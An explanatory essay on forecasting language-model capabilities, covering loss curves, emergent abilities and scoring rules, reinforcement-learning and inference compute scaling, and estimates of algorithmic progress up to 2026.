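### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

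OpenAI attempted both predictions while it was still training GPT-4. According to its GPT-4 Technical Report (2023), researchers fitted a curve to the losses of smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The extended curve accurately predicted GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's own code.

OpenAI tested whether it could predict GPT-4's programming ability using HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems that a computer can mark. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The average of −ln(pass rate), where the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that solve a problem, fell as a power law of training compute. A pass rate of 10% gives 2.3 on this measure. If more compute halves that to 1.15, the pass rate rises to 32%. Using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's results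 well for most of the groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

The researchers could use a problem only if every small model solved it at least once in a large number of attempts, because the logarithm of a zero success rate is infinite. They could therefore forecast that a rare success would become common, but not that a model would start to do something its predecessors never did.

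GPT-4 also reversed a trend found through the Inverse Scaling Prize, a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In one winning task, Hindsight Neglect, the model reads about a bet and its outcome and has to say whether taking the bet was a good decision. Someone who stakes their savings at poor odds has decided badly even if they win. Before GPT-4, larger models had more often judged the decision by its outcome. GPT-4 got nearly every question right, although a forecaster who extended the trend would have expected it to do very badly.

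### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

A year earlier, Jason Wei and colleagues had collected many cases in which small models' results did not indicate what larger ones could do. Their paper, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a test of three-digit addition and similar sums, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then improved sharply. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, several families of models scored no better than chance at about 10²² FLOP but much better at 3–5 × 10²³. On a test of whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, models trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP still scored no better than chance, and Google's PaLM did better only at 2.5 × 10²⁴.

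Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the scoring rule can create the jump. Suppose a ten-digit answer earns a point only if every digit is correct. A model that gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, earns the point with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of correct digits | Wholly correct answers |
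|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 9.9 | 90% |

Raising a model's accuracy on single digits from 50% to 70% barely changes its score for whole answers, while raising it from 90% to 99% adds 55 percentage points. A short test can miss the early progress, because a model that gets 0.1% of answers right has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a hundred questions, the same score as a model that can't do arithmetic at all.

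Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo checked this on GPT-3. When they marked its sums by the number of wrong digits, the jump became a steady improvement, and when they used more questions, even the smaller models scored above chance. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92% of its emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. This is good evidence that scoring rules cause many of the jumps. But someone who needs correct sums can't use an answer with nine correct digits out of ten, so the jump in fully correct answers is the one that matters to them, whatever causes it.

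Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, combine this argument with the scaling laws. The loss on a digit, L, is −ln(p), so the chance of getting T tokens right in a row is

accuracy = e^(−L × T).

If L falls as a power law of training compute, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute, which is the shape researchers usually find for benchmark scores. Near the top of the curve, the share of wrong answers is about L × T, so halving that share means halving L. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that this takes about 90 times the training compute, using the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published. The refitted constants give about 50 times.

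The same formula suggests that the scoring rule only partly explains sudden jumps. If the loss on each digit fell as slowly as the removable loss on ordinary text, raising the ten-digit score from 1% to 50% would take about 40,000 times as much computation. Many of the jumps that Wei and colleagues collected took only ten to a hundred times as much. On those tasks, the models must have improved much faster than their average loss did, which fits the theory that networks learn separate skills one at a time.

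### Why test scores are hard to predict

A multiple-choice score is harder to predict than loss because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 20% and the most tempting wrong option 15%, so it answers correctly. If a larger model gives them 30% and 35%, it answers incorrectly, even though it gives the right answer a higher probability than the smaller model did. Loss depends only on the probability of the text that actually came next, not on how the model divides the rest among the alternatives.

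Among models trained with the same recipe, loss is still a good summary of ability. Models of different sizes that train on the same text and reach the same loss usually do about equally well on tests. On some tests, though, scores stay at chance until the loss falls below a certain value, even if the test gives partial credit. A forecaster learns that value only after some model has passed it. Errors also build up when a forecaster predicts loss from compute and then uses that loss to predict test scores, so predicting scores directly from compute can work better.

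What a model can do also depends on how people use it. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The model solved about 33% of them with simple tools for running commands and editing files, and 62.2% with the best publicly known setup, although its loss was the same in both cases.

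Pimpale and colleagues also tested how well several methods would have forecast the scores of later models. They sorted 38 models with results on six benchmarks into four groups by release date, then predicted each group's scores after fitting each method to all the earlier groups. Some methods predicted benchmark scores directly from training compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, such as a rating based on people's choices between pairs of anonymous answers, or the single number that best accounts for a model's results across many benchmarks. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, for frontier models.

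| Starting point | Straight to the score | Through human ratings | Through combined benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

The best forecasting method for frontier models used their release date, not computing power. When Pimpale and colleagues looked at all the models, compute was the better guide, with a typical error of 10.2 points against 14.6 for the date. Developers release models of very different sizes in any given month, so a forecaster can infer little about an arbitrary model from its date. But for the best models, the date reflects both the growth in compute and the improvement in methods. The data included few frontier models, so the differences in the table could partly be noise.

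This experiment also indirectly tests whether loss predicts capability. Pimpale and colleagues adjusted each compute figure to the smallest amount that would give the same loss under the Chinchilla formula, to avoid overrating models trained on unusually large amounts of text. Each adjusted figure therefore corresponds to one predicted loss. For frontier models, forecasts based on that predicted loss were worse than forecasts based on release date in two of the three comparisons, probably because the formula describes one training recipe and leaves out later improvements in methods.

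"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" used release dates and human ratings to predict that models would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified with simple tools, and 87% with the best setups, by the start of 2026. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, about six points below the higher forecast. That is a good result for a forecast made nearly a year ahead, but the test already existed and models were already solving more than half of it.

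### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, from GPT-3.5 onwards. It had measured all of them on the same sample of its own code, before reinforcement learning. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists the main values and the abilities that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, connects with them.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Ability |
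|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | under 0.8 | under 2.23 | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Striking results on open mathematical problems |

These small differences are averages per token, so they add up over a longer passage. Reducing the error from 0.99 to 0.76 makes the correct continuation of a hundred tokens about ten billion (e²³) times as probable. Some of that gain may come from better predicting trivial things, such as how a programmer names variables, so we can't treat it as a gain in ability.

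Mowshowitz notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came nearly three years later, and began to fall again with GPT-5.3. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was larger than the models released around it and scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) measured the acceleration for METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. They fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that date and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a factor between about four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

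Forecasts depend heavily on which of these rates continues. Pachocki expects further abilities that will change the field to emerge when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from a loss of 0.76, OpenAI would reach the middle of that range in a little over three years at the old rate and in about five months at the new one. The new rate is based on less than a year of data, and whether it lasts depends on what caused it.

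### Why the loss began to fall faster

One explanation is that OpenAI applied years of delayed improvements all at once. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had widely known trouble scaling up its pretraining runs for about two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, then described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition together. In gw's account, OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had saved up, and used computing power it had not yet been able to put into pretraining. gw does not claim to be certain of this, but considers it the default explanation and faults METR for leaving it out.

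This would make the steep fall mostly temporary. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model at 0.76 in the autumn of 2026, the loss fell by 0.15, or about 0.04 a year on average. That is about twice the rate that Cotra and Denain measured before the break and about a quarter of the rate after it. If OpenAI has now caught up, a forecaster should expect a rate closer to the average.

The curve could also be partly an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord is worried about this, and that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the shape, but points out that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for it. Suppose GPT-4 reads a file as 100 tokens with a loss of 0.91 each, 91 in total. If a new model predicts the file equally well but reads it as 91 longer tokens,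 its loss per token is 1.00, so it appears to be worse. This error would hide progress made around 2024 and make the early part of the curve too flat. It would not explain the steep fall in 2026, unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

Another weakness of prediction error is that it depends on the text chosen for the test. A developer who puts more code into the training data will probably lower the loss on code more than the loss on other text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, lists the share of code among the unglamorous choices that may bring future gains. He takes OpenAI's figures as proof that pretraining is still improving, but wishes they were plotted against training compute. Without such a plot, outsiders can't tell how much of the fall in loss came from larger runs and how much from better methods or data.

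The most consequential explanation is that AI systems have begun to speed up AI research. If they have, each better model would help build the next, and the loss might keep falling at the new rate or faster. Pachocki thinks AI research could see a burst of discoveries like the one in mathematics as early as 2027. But much of the work behind a model that OpenAI released in early 2026 must date from 2025 or before, when AI could contribute less. The published losses also don't distinguish help from AI from ordinary good work by people.

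A similar dispute about test scores is a reason for caution. In late 2025, Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and many people credited AI coding assistants. nostalgebraist (2024) points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread started that year and still active, that OpenAI's models had sped up by about the same factor in 2024, before such assistants were very useful. Each company sped up once, so the explanation may simply be that Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI.

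Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published in December 2026, offers a partial test of whether OpenAI was only catching up. If it was, a competitor that had not fallen behind should show no comparable break. According to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the acceleration is less clear than OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat, and METR thinks this may account for part of the difference. So delayed work probably explains much of OpenAI's break, but perhaps not all of it. The two companies measured their losses on different text, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared.

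### Loss and test scores changed pace at different times

If loss tracked ability closely, improvements in the two should speed up together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures of ability around 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. These models improved two to three times as fast as other models. The three measures were METR's time horizon, the Epoch Capabilities Index and a combined index of mathematics tests. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The pace of progress did not change on the fourth measure, a set of machine learning problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI warns that the three faster measures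 concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

OpenAI's loss barely moved during that acceleration. Then in early 2026 the loss began to fall much faster, but neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own capability index showed a matching change, as METR researchers noted in December 2026. In an unfinished note, they suggest a possible explanation, which is that models also differ in how well they use a long answer, and this skill raises test scores but hardly affects loss.

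Ability kept growing while the loss curve was flat, and a steep drop in loss has not yet produced a visible jump in general test scores. Anyone tracking only loss from 2023 to 2025 would have missed most of the progress in those years.

### Does loss track intelligence?

Pachocki argues that most techniques in modern AI only harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict or compress a very large body of text. Prediction and compression are equivalent because a program can store a token in −log₂(p) bits if the model gave that token a probability *p*. At a loss of 0.99, OpenAI's code takes 1.43 bits per token, and at 0.76 it takes 1.10, or 23% less. To compress text this well, a model has to find regularities in it, and some of those reflect how programs, people or proofs work.

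He also argues on practical grounds, KIberblick reports, that perplexity is a more lasting measure than benchmarks. Models soon reach the top of any benchmark, so researchers keep replacing their tests, while perplexity has stayed the same measure for years and has reliably signalled new abilities. He admits that perplexity doesn't show how well a model does particular tasks, that reasoning improves ability without lowering perplexity, and that nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Near the lowest possible value, a tiny drop might correspond to a large gain in ability.

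Yudkowsky objects to the word "announced" because nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki matched the abilities to the losses after the models existed, and with only a few points, almost any sequence of rising abilities would fit a falling curve. Pachocki's claim about losses of 0.68 to 0.70 is a real prediction, but it is weak because he does not know which abilities will appear there and thinks that perhaps nobody is testing for them today. Finding something impressive in a model at 0.69 would seem to confirm the prediction, but finding nothing would not refute it, since people may have missed the ability.

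Taken literally, Yudkowsky's objection goes too far, since OpenAI predicted GPT-4's scores on most of HumanEval before training ended. Its researchers could do this because they had small models that sometimes solved the problems. They had no such partial successes to extrapolate from for open problems in mathematics. According to Pachocki, soon after OpenAI switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to long-standing problems appeared one after another in a single chat thread. His description suggests that OpenAI had not forecast this.

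Pachocki has good grounds for saying that, among one company's models, a lower loss usually goes with greater general ability. Yudkowsky is right that we can't tell from this which abilities will appear or when. A developer could make its next claim about loss much more informative by naming the tests and expected scores in advance, as OpenAI's researchers did for GPT-4 while it was still in training. Predicting specific abilities matters for proposals to limit development by loss, because such a limit is supposed to stop developers before a dangerous ability appears.

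### How the measure changes the gap between two models

People who agree on how two models perform could still disagree about whether the gap between them is growing. Fogelson and colleagues compare a leading developer, which spends more on training every year, with a smaller one whose budget stays fixed. Both benefit from better chips and methods, so the smaller developer's models also improve, but more slowly.

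Suppose a task has *n* steps and fails if any step goes wrong. If the chance of an error at each step is ε, a model completes the task with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. The longest task it can complete half the time therefore has about 0.69/ε steps. The table uses invented error rates.

| | Small developer | Leading developer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per step, today | 10% | 5% | 5 points |
| Errors per step, later | 1% | 0.1% | 0.9 points |
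| Longest task, today | 7 steps | 14 steps | 7 steps |
| Longest task, later | 69 steps | 693 steps | 624 steps |

For the same two models, the gap in error rates has shrunk to less than a fifth of its original size, while the gap in task length has become about ninety times as large.

Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap between two developers eventually disappears if the measure has an upper limit, as a test score does, or a lower limit, as loss does, because both developers approach the same limit. If the measure has no limit, the gap normally disappears only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which itself grows extremely slowly. Task length and the ratio of two players' strengths in a game grow faster, so the leader keeps an advantage on those measures.

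The rule describes the very long run, and the gap in a test score can widen for years before it closes. The rule also assumes that the smaller developer continues to benefit from progress elsewhere, which may not happen if the leading companies keep their methods secret. The calculation of task length assumes that mistakes are independent and cannot be corrected, but a model that notices its own mistakes can complete longer tasks than the calculation predicts.

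Which measure matters depends on the user. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers. One checks the model's work every few hours and wants each piece to be right, so a better model is worth little to them once cheap models rarely make mistakes. The other wants to hand over the longest possible project, so the leading model remains worth paying for.

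## Computation spent on reinforcement learning and on answering

OpenAI's models kept improving while its loss curve was nearly flat, and Mowshowitz concludes that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from what it did after pretraining. The clearest case is the improvement from GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to o3, released in April 2025. Their pretraining losses were roughly equal, but Lorica gives them capability scores of 127 and 149, which appear to come from an index that Anthropic calculates itself. Epoch AI scores them at 129 and 147 on its own index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either but scored only 138.

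OpenAI put far more computation into reinforcement learning for o3 than for earlier models, and o3 wrote out long chains of reasoning before it answered. The formula C ≈ 6 × N × D leaves out the computation used for both. This hardly mattered for those earlier models, because reinforcement learning took a tiny share of their training compute and their answers were short. Once both uses of computation grew, a single figure for training compute was no longer enough to describe a model.

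### Practice on problems that a computer can mark

OpenAI has not published its method. AI Futures Project's best guess, in *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, is that OpenAI gave ordinary pretrained models reinforcement learning on automatically graded problems and further training on high-quality data.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe this kind of training in detail. Each round of practice has four steps:

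1. The model writes 16 attempts at each of 48 maths problems.
2. A program checks the final answers and gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The program subtracts the average reward for that problem from each attempt's reward.
4. It adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

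If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt counts +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are right, every attempt counts 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 20 attempts has a 56% chance of at least one success in 16, while one that solves it once in 1,000 has a 1.6% chance. Reinforcement learning therefore depends on pretraining to produce a model that sometimes succeeds.

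In reinforcement learning, each token takes about 2 operations per parameter to generate and 6 to learn from, or 8 in total, compared with 6 in pretraining. Chips also sit idle while the longest attempts finish, which is one reason researchers often count chip-hours instead of operations. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They put the increase in reinforcement learning compute from OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, to its o3 at more than tenfold.

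### Longer answers

A model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token it writes, whether the question is easy or hard, so it has to write more tokens to use more computation on a hard question. The intermediate results stay in the text, where the model can use them in later steps, much as a person doing long division uses the numbers already on the paper. Reinforcement learning makes the extra length useful because attempts in which the model catches its own mistakes succeed more often, earn more reward and become more common.

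When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's scores on AIME, an American school mathematics competition. One plotted the score against the computation used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the computation used for answering. In both, the score rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of computation, so each tenfold increase in computation added about the same number of points. OpenAI left the numbers off both computation axes, so outsiders could compare the slopes but could not work out how much computation any score had taken.

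OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. According to *o3 oh my*, o3 scored 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, compared with 78% for o1.

### Many attempts and a choice among them

A developer can also have the model try the same problem several times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

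1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If *p* is 5%, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success. But attempts by one model often fail for the same reason, for example because the model lacks a fact or misreads the question each time. The table compares two invented tests on which a model solves 5% of the problems at the first attempt. On test A, it has a 5% chance of solving each problem. On test B, it has a 50% chance of solving one problem in ten and no chance of solving the rest.

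| Attempts per problem | Solved at least once, test A | Solved at least once, test B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 10% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 10% |

Nobody can tell from the first-attempt score alone which of these tests a real one resembles.

Making more attempts helps only if the right answer can be recognised among them. Choosing an attempt at random would leave the success rate at 5%, the same as for a single attempt. A computer can check a formal proof perfectly, but most checks are less reliable. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is right, and a checker passes every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. Of 1,000 attempts, it passes about one right answer and ten wrong ones, so only about one in eleven passing answers is right. More attempts produce more passing answers, but the share that are right stays the same.

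Without a checker, the developer can take the most common answer. This works even if the model is usually wrong, as long as the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time, more attempts make the developer more likely to choose the wrong answer. On AIME, OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a separately trained scoring program chose among 1,000.

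The o3 results on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that test reasoning on unfamiliar tasks, made the price of this method widely known. François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize, reported that o3 scored 75.7% within the competition's $10,000 computing limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation (quoted in Willison, 2024). o3 made 6 attempts at each puzzle in the smaller run and 1,024 in the larger one. The ARC Prize first estimated that the smaller run cost about $20 a puzzle. At the same price per operation, the larger run would have cost about $3,400 a puzzle.

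The extra computation roughly halved o3's failure rate, from 24.3% to 12.5%. But o3 already had most of its lead over GPT-4o, which had scored 5%, in the run that used less computation, so the extra computation does not explain most of that lead. OpenAI had also trained o3 on the test's public practice puzzles.

On broader tests, extra computation per answer has added less. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its models that use more computation per answer. On Epoch AI's index, the Pro versions of five models from o3 to GPT-5.5 scored between 0.3 and 3 points above the standard versions, and the margins of error are about as large as these gains. But the standard versions already reason at length, so this comparison measures only the benefit of adding computation beyond that.

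### How far the results of practice can be predicted

Pretraining had scaling laws by 2020, while developers were still choosing methods for reinforcement learning largely by trial and error. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours to look for a comparable law. They measured the pass rate R, the share of attempts that were right, on 1,000 maths problems they had kept out of the training, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

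R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the computation spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that R₀ is 20%, A is 60%, C_mid is 10,000 chip-hours and B is 1.

| Chip-hours | Pass rate | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
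|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23.6% | |
| 10,000 | 40.0% | 16.4 points |
| 100,000 | 56.4% | 16.4 points |
| 1,000,000 | 59.6% | 3.2 points |

To test the law, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model and extended it to 100,000. The results followed the extended curve closely. Results for a larger mixture-of-experts model also matched the prediction when they extended its curve from 16,000 chip-hours to 45,000.

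Different methods had different ceilings, and some that did better in short runs did worse in long ones. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer, a seemingly minor change, raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61%. A plateau may therefore reflect the method rather than the model, and researchers who compare methods only in short runs may choose the wrong one.

The ceiling also applies only to one model practising on one set of problems. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) points out that, in the same experiments, the larger model matched and then passed the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. This gives some support to Pachocki's view that such methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining.

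*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026) compared the S-curve with a simpler logarithmic law, in which each tenfold increase in computation adds a fixed number of points. On average, each accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the runs used for fitting. The invented example suggests why. From 1,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, the S-curve adds 16.4 points per tenfold increase, just as a logarithmic law would. The two laws diverge only near the plateau, which most experiments are too small to reach. At a million chip-hours, the logarithmic law would predict 73% instead of the S-curve's 60%.

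*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* also found that predictions were highly reliable for mathematics up to twice the computation used to fit them, but less reliable for coding and planning. The forecast for Chinchilla, by comparison, extrapolated roughly 190-fold. The regularity claim also holds for reinforcement learning, but researchers have so far confirmed it only for much smaller extrapolations.

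### Whether the returns are poor

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning yields little per unit of computation. One of his arguments is that when a program marks only the final answer right or wrong, the model learns at most one bit from an attempt that may run to thousands of tokens. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, an attempt could be about 14,000 tokens long. In pretraining, every token carries information. Even OpenAI's model with a loss of 0.76 has about 1.1 bits left to learn per token of code, or about 15,000 bits in a 14,000-token passage.

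This count leaves out how useful each bit is. Many of the bits in ordinary text are about trivial matters, while the one bit from an attempt shows whether the model's whole approach worked. The argument explains why reinforcement learning takes so much computation per bit, but not how much each bit improves the model's ability.

Ord's other argument is based on the o1 charts, which he reads as showing that the score rose about half as fast with reinforcement learning compute as with inference compute. If so, a developer would need a hundred times as much reinforcement learning to match the benefit of ten times as much computation per answer. Jones found a much better trade-off for training in Hex, where ten times as much training replaced fifteen times as much search. But Ord's estimate comes from one model, one mathematics competition and charts without numbers.

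The first large uses of reinforcement learning improved models substantially for little extra training compute. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same pretrained network as DeepSeek-V3, and R1 scores 139.7 on Epoch AI's index, against V3's 133.1. That gap equals more than a year of progress at the 6 points a year that Epoch AI measured for models without reasoning. R1 had other training as well, but the 3.75% for R1-Zero gives a rough idea of the extra compute.

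Later gains required more compute. Reinforcement learning compute increased more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and the score rose from 142.7 to 147.1, although other changes may have contributed. How much compute a tenfold increase adds also depends on the starting point. If reinforcement learning begins at 3.75% of pretraining compute and pretraining stays the same, the first tenfold increase raises total training compute by about a third. The second more than triples the total, and the third multiplies it by about eight. Ord's conclusion about poor returns can therefore be right about future increases even though the early returns were excellent.

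If so, progress should slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the budget. Epoch AI's index showed no such slowdown by mid-2026. The best score rose about 15 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at about the same rate from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. This is only a weak test of Ord's argument. Cotra and Denain found that pretraining also began to improve faster in early 2026, which may have hidden a slowdown in the gains from reinforcement learning.

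### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI has more than one estimate of when progress sped up. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on its index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI fitted a trend line with one change in slope to the best scores and found that progress became 90% faster in April 2024. It also found that METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024.

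April is five months before the first reasoning model. The date may be imprecise, since individual scores from that period are uncertain by several points. But Epoch AI's data also show that models without reasoning began improving faster. Their best score rose by 1.4 points in the thirteen months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, and by 10 points in the next eleven months, up to GPT-4.5. So reasoning models probably account for much of the acceleration, but not all of it.

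Epoch AI warns that the split between reasoning and other models is not clean. Within a few months, developers began to use more reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, and their models began to write out their reasoning. Because these changes came together, one cannot tell from the trend how much each contributed. Epoch AI also found that several other accelerating curves fitted the data well, so it could not determine a growth rate.

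Companies also made the change at different times. According to nostalgebraist, the industry's acceleration in 2024 was really OpenAI's, because its models pulled ahead and set the best scores. A change in the industry's trend may therefore reflect when one company adopted a method, even if computing power grew steadily.

### Several budgets instead of one

A model's ability now depends on at least three amounts of computation: how much the developer uses for pretraining, how much it uses for reinforcement learning, and how much the model may use for each answer. The third can change after training. A model of Chinchilla's size that makes 100 attempts at a question, writing 30,000 tokens of reasoning in each, uses about 4.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, 3,000 times as much as for a single answer of 1,000 tokens. At that rate, answering 1.4 million questions would take as much computation as training Chinchilla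 did.

A comparison between two models therefore means little unless readers know how much computation each could use to answer. Epoch AI's list of scores includes labels such as "o3 (high)", "GPT-5.2 (xhigh)" and "Claude 3.7 Sonnet (64k thinking)". The last refers to a limit on reasoning tokens, which readers can convert into operations if they know the model's size. "High" is only the name of a setting, and it may not mean the same amount of computation at two companies, or in two models from one company.

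Lawmakers have the same difficulty. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that the AI laws then being drafted were largely based on the assumption that larger pretraining runs were the path to more capable systems. He also cited growing evidence that pretraining might be "hitting a wall". OpenAI's loss has since begun to fall quickly again, but his warning about the laws still applies because a model can also gain ability through reasoning, which a count of pretraining operations leaves out.

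Trends from before 2024 are based on models that had little reinforcement learning and gave short answers, so they can fail when developers shift computation from one use to another. For example, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less total computation than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on reinforcement learning and other later training for a smaller model. GPT-5 still scored 150 on Epoch AI's index, 12 points more than GPT-4.5, though a forecaster who knew only the two totals would have expected it to be weaker.

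## Dividing the credit between computation and better methods

GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.5 must have come mostly from algorithmic progress, which in many studies includes better training text as well as better methods.

### What computation leaves unexplained

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to train models with an old method and a new one, then compare how many operations each needs to reach the same loss or score. The ratio of the old method's count to the new one's is the compute-equivalent gain. Outsiders can't do this with methods that companies keep secret, so many estimates come from statistics on released models. Researchers estimate how much improvement the growth in computation should have produced and credit the rest to better methods.

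Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best test score rises by 30 points in a year when the largest training run grows tenfold. How much of that gain to credit to better methods depends on how many points the tenfold increase in computation would have added by itself.

| Value of ten times the computation | Points left for methods | Implied gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 5 | 1.6-fold |
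| 20 points | 10 | 3.2-fold |
| 15 points | 15 | 10-fold |
| 10 points | 20 | 100-fold |

A researcher who underestimates how much computation raises scores will overstate the contribution of better methods in two ways. The researcher will credit too many points to better methods, and will then convert each of those points into too much computation.

As in computer chess, computation and methods have improved together, so almost any division of the credit fits the historical record. The same problem arises with the rapid fall in the loss of OpenAI's models in 2026, which gw attributes both to larger training runs and to two years of saved-up research. To separate the two causes, a researcher needs models that differ in only one of them, such as a small and a large model trained with the same recipe.

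Some work on methods also looks like growth in computation. As chips get faster and training runs use more of them, engineers have to work hard to keep the chips busy. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that if a company gets the same percentage of peak speed from a much larger system, outsiders will see fast growth in computation and no algorithmic progress.

### From 44-fold to 22,000-fold

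Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown published an early estimate of the gains from better methods in 2020. They estimated that by 2019, developers could match AlexNet, the neural network that transformed image recognition in 2012, with 44 times less computation, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year.

In 2024 Anson Ho and other researchers made a similar estimate for language models, using data on hundreds of them. They put the gain from 2012 to 2023 at about 22,000-fold, or 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues, who report this estimate and the earlier one, note that Parker Whitfill has since argued that the 22,000-fold figure may be about ten times too high. Developers with more computation also tend to have better methods, so it is easy in a statistical study to credit one with gains that came from the other.

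Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took more care to separate the two. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability, the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b.

Here k is the value of computation and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, made separately from b, comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Each family has four sizes trained with the same recipe, so differences in ability within a family come from computation alone. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the computation adds about 0.39 to a model's ability. For comparison, GPT-5's ability is 0.56 higher than GPT-4.5's.

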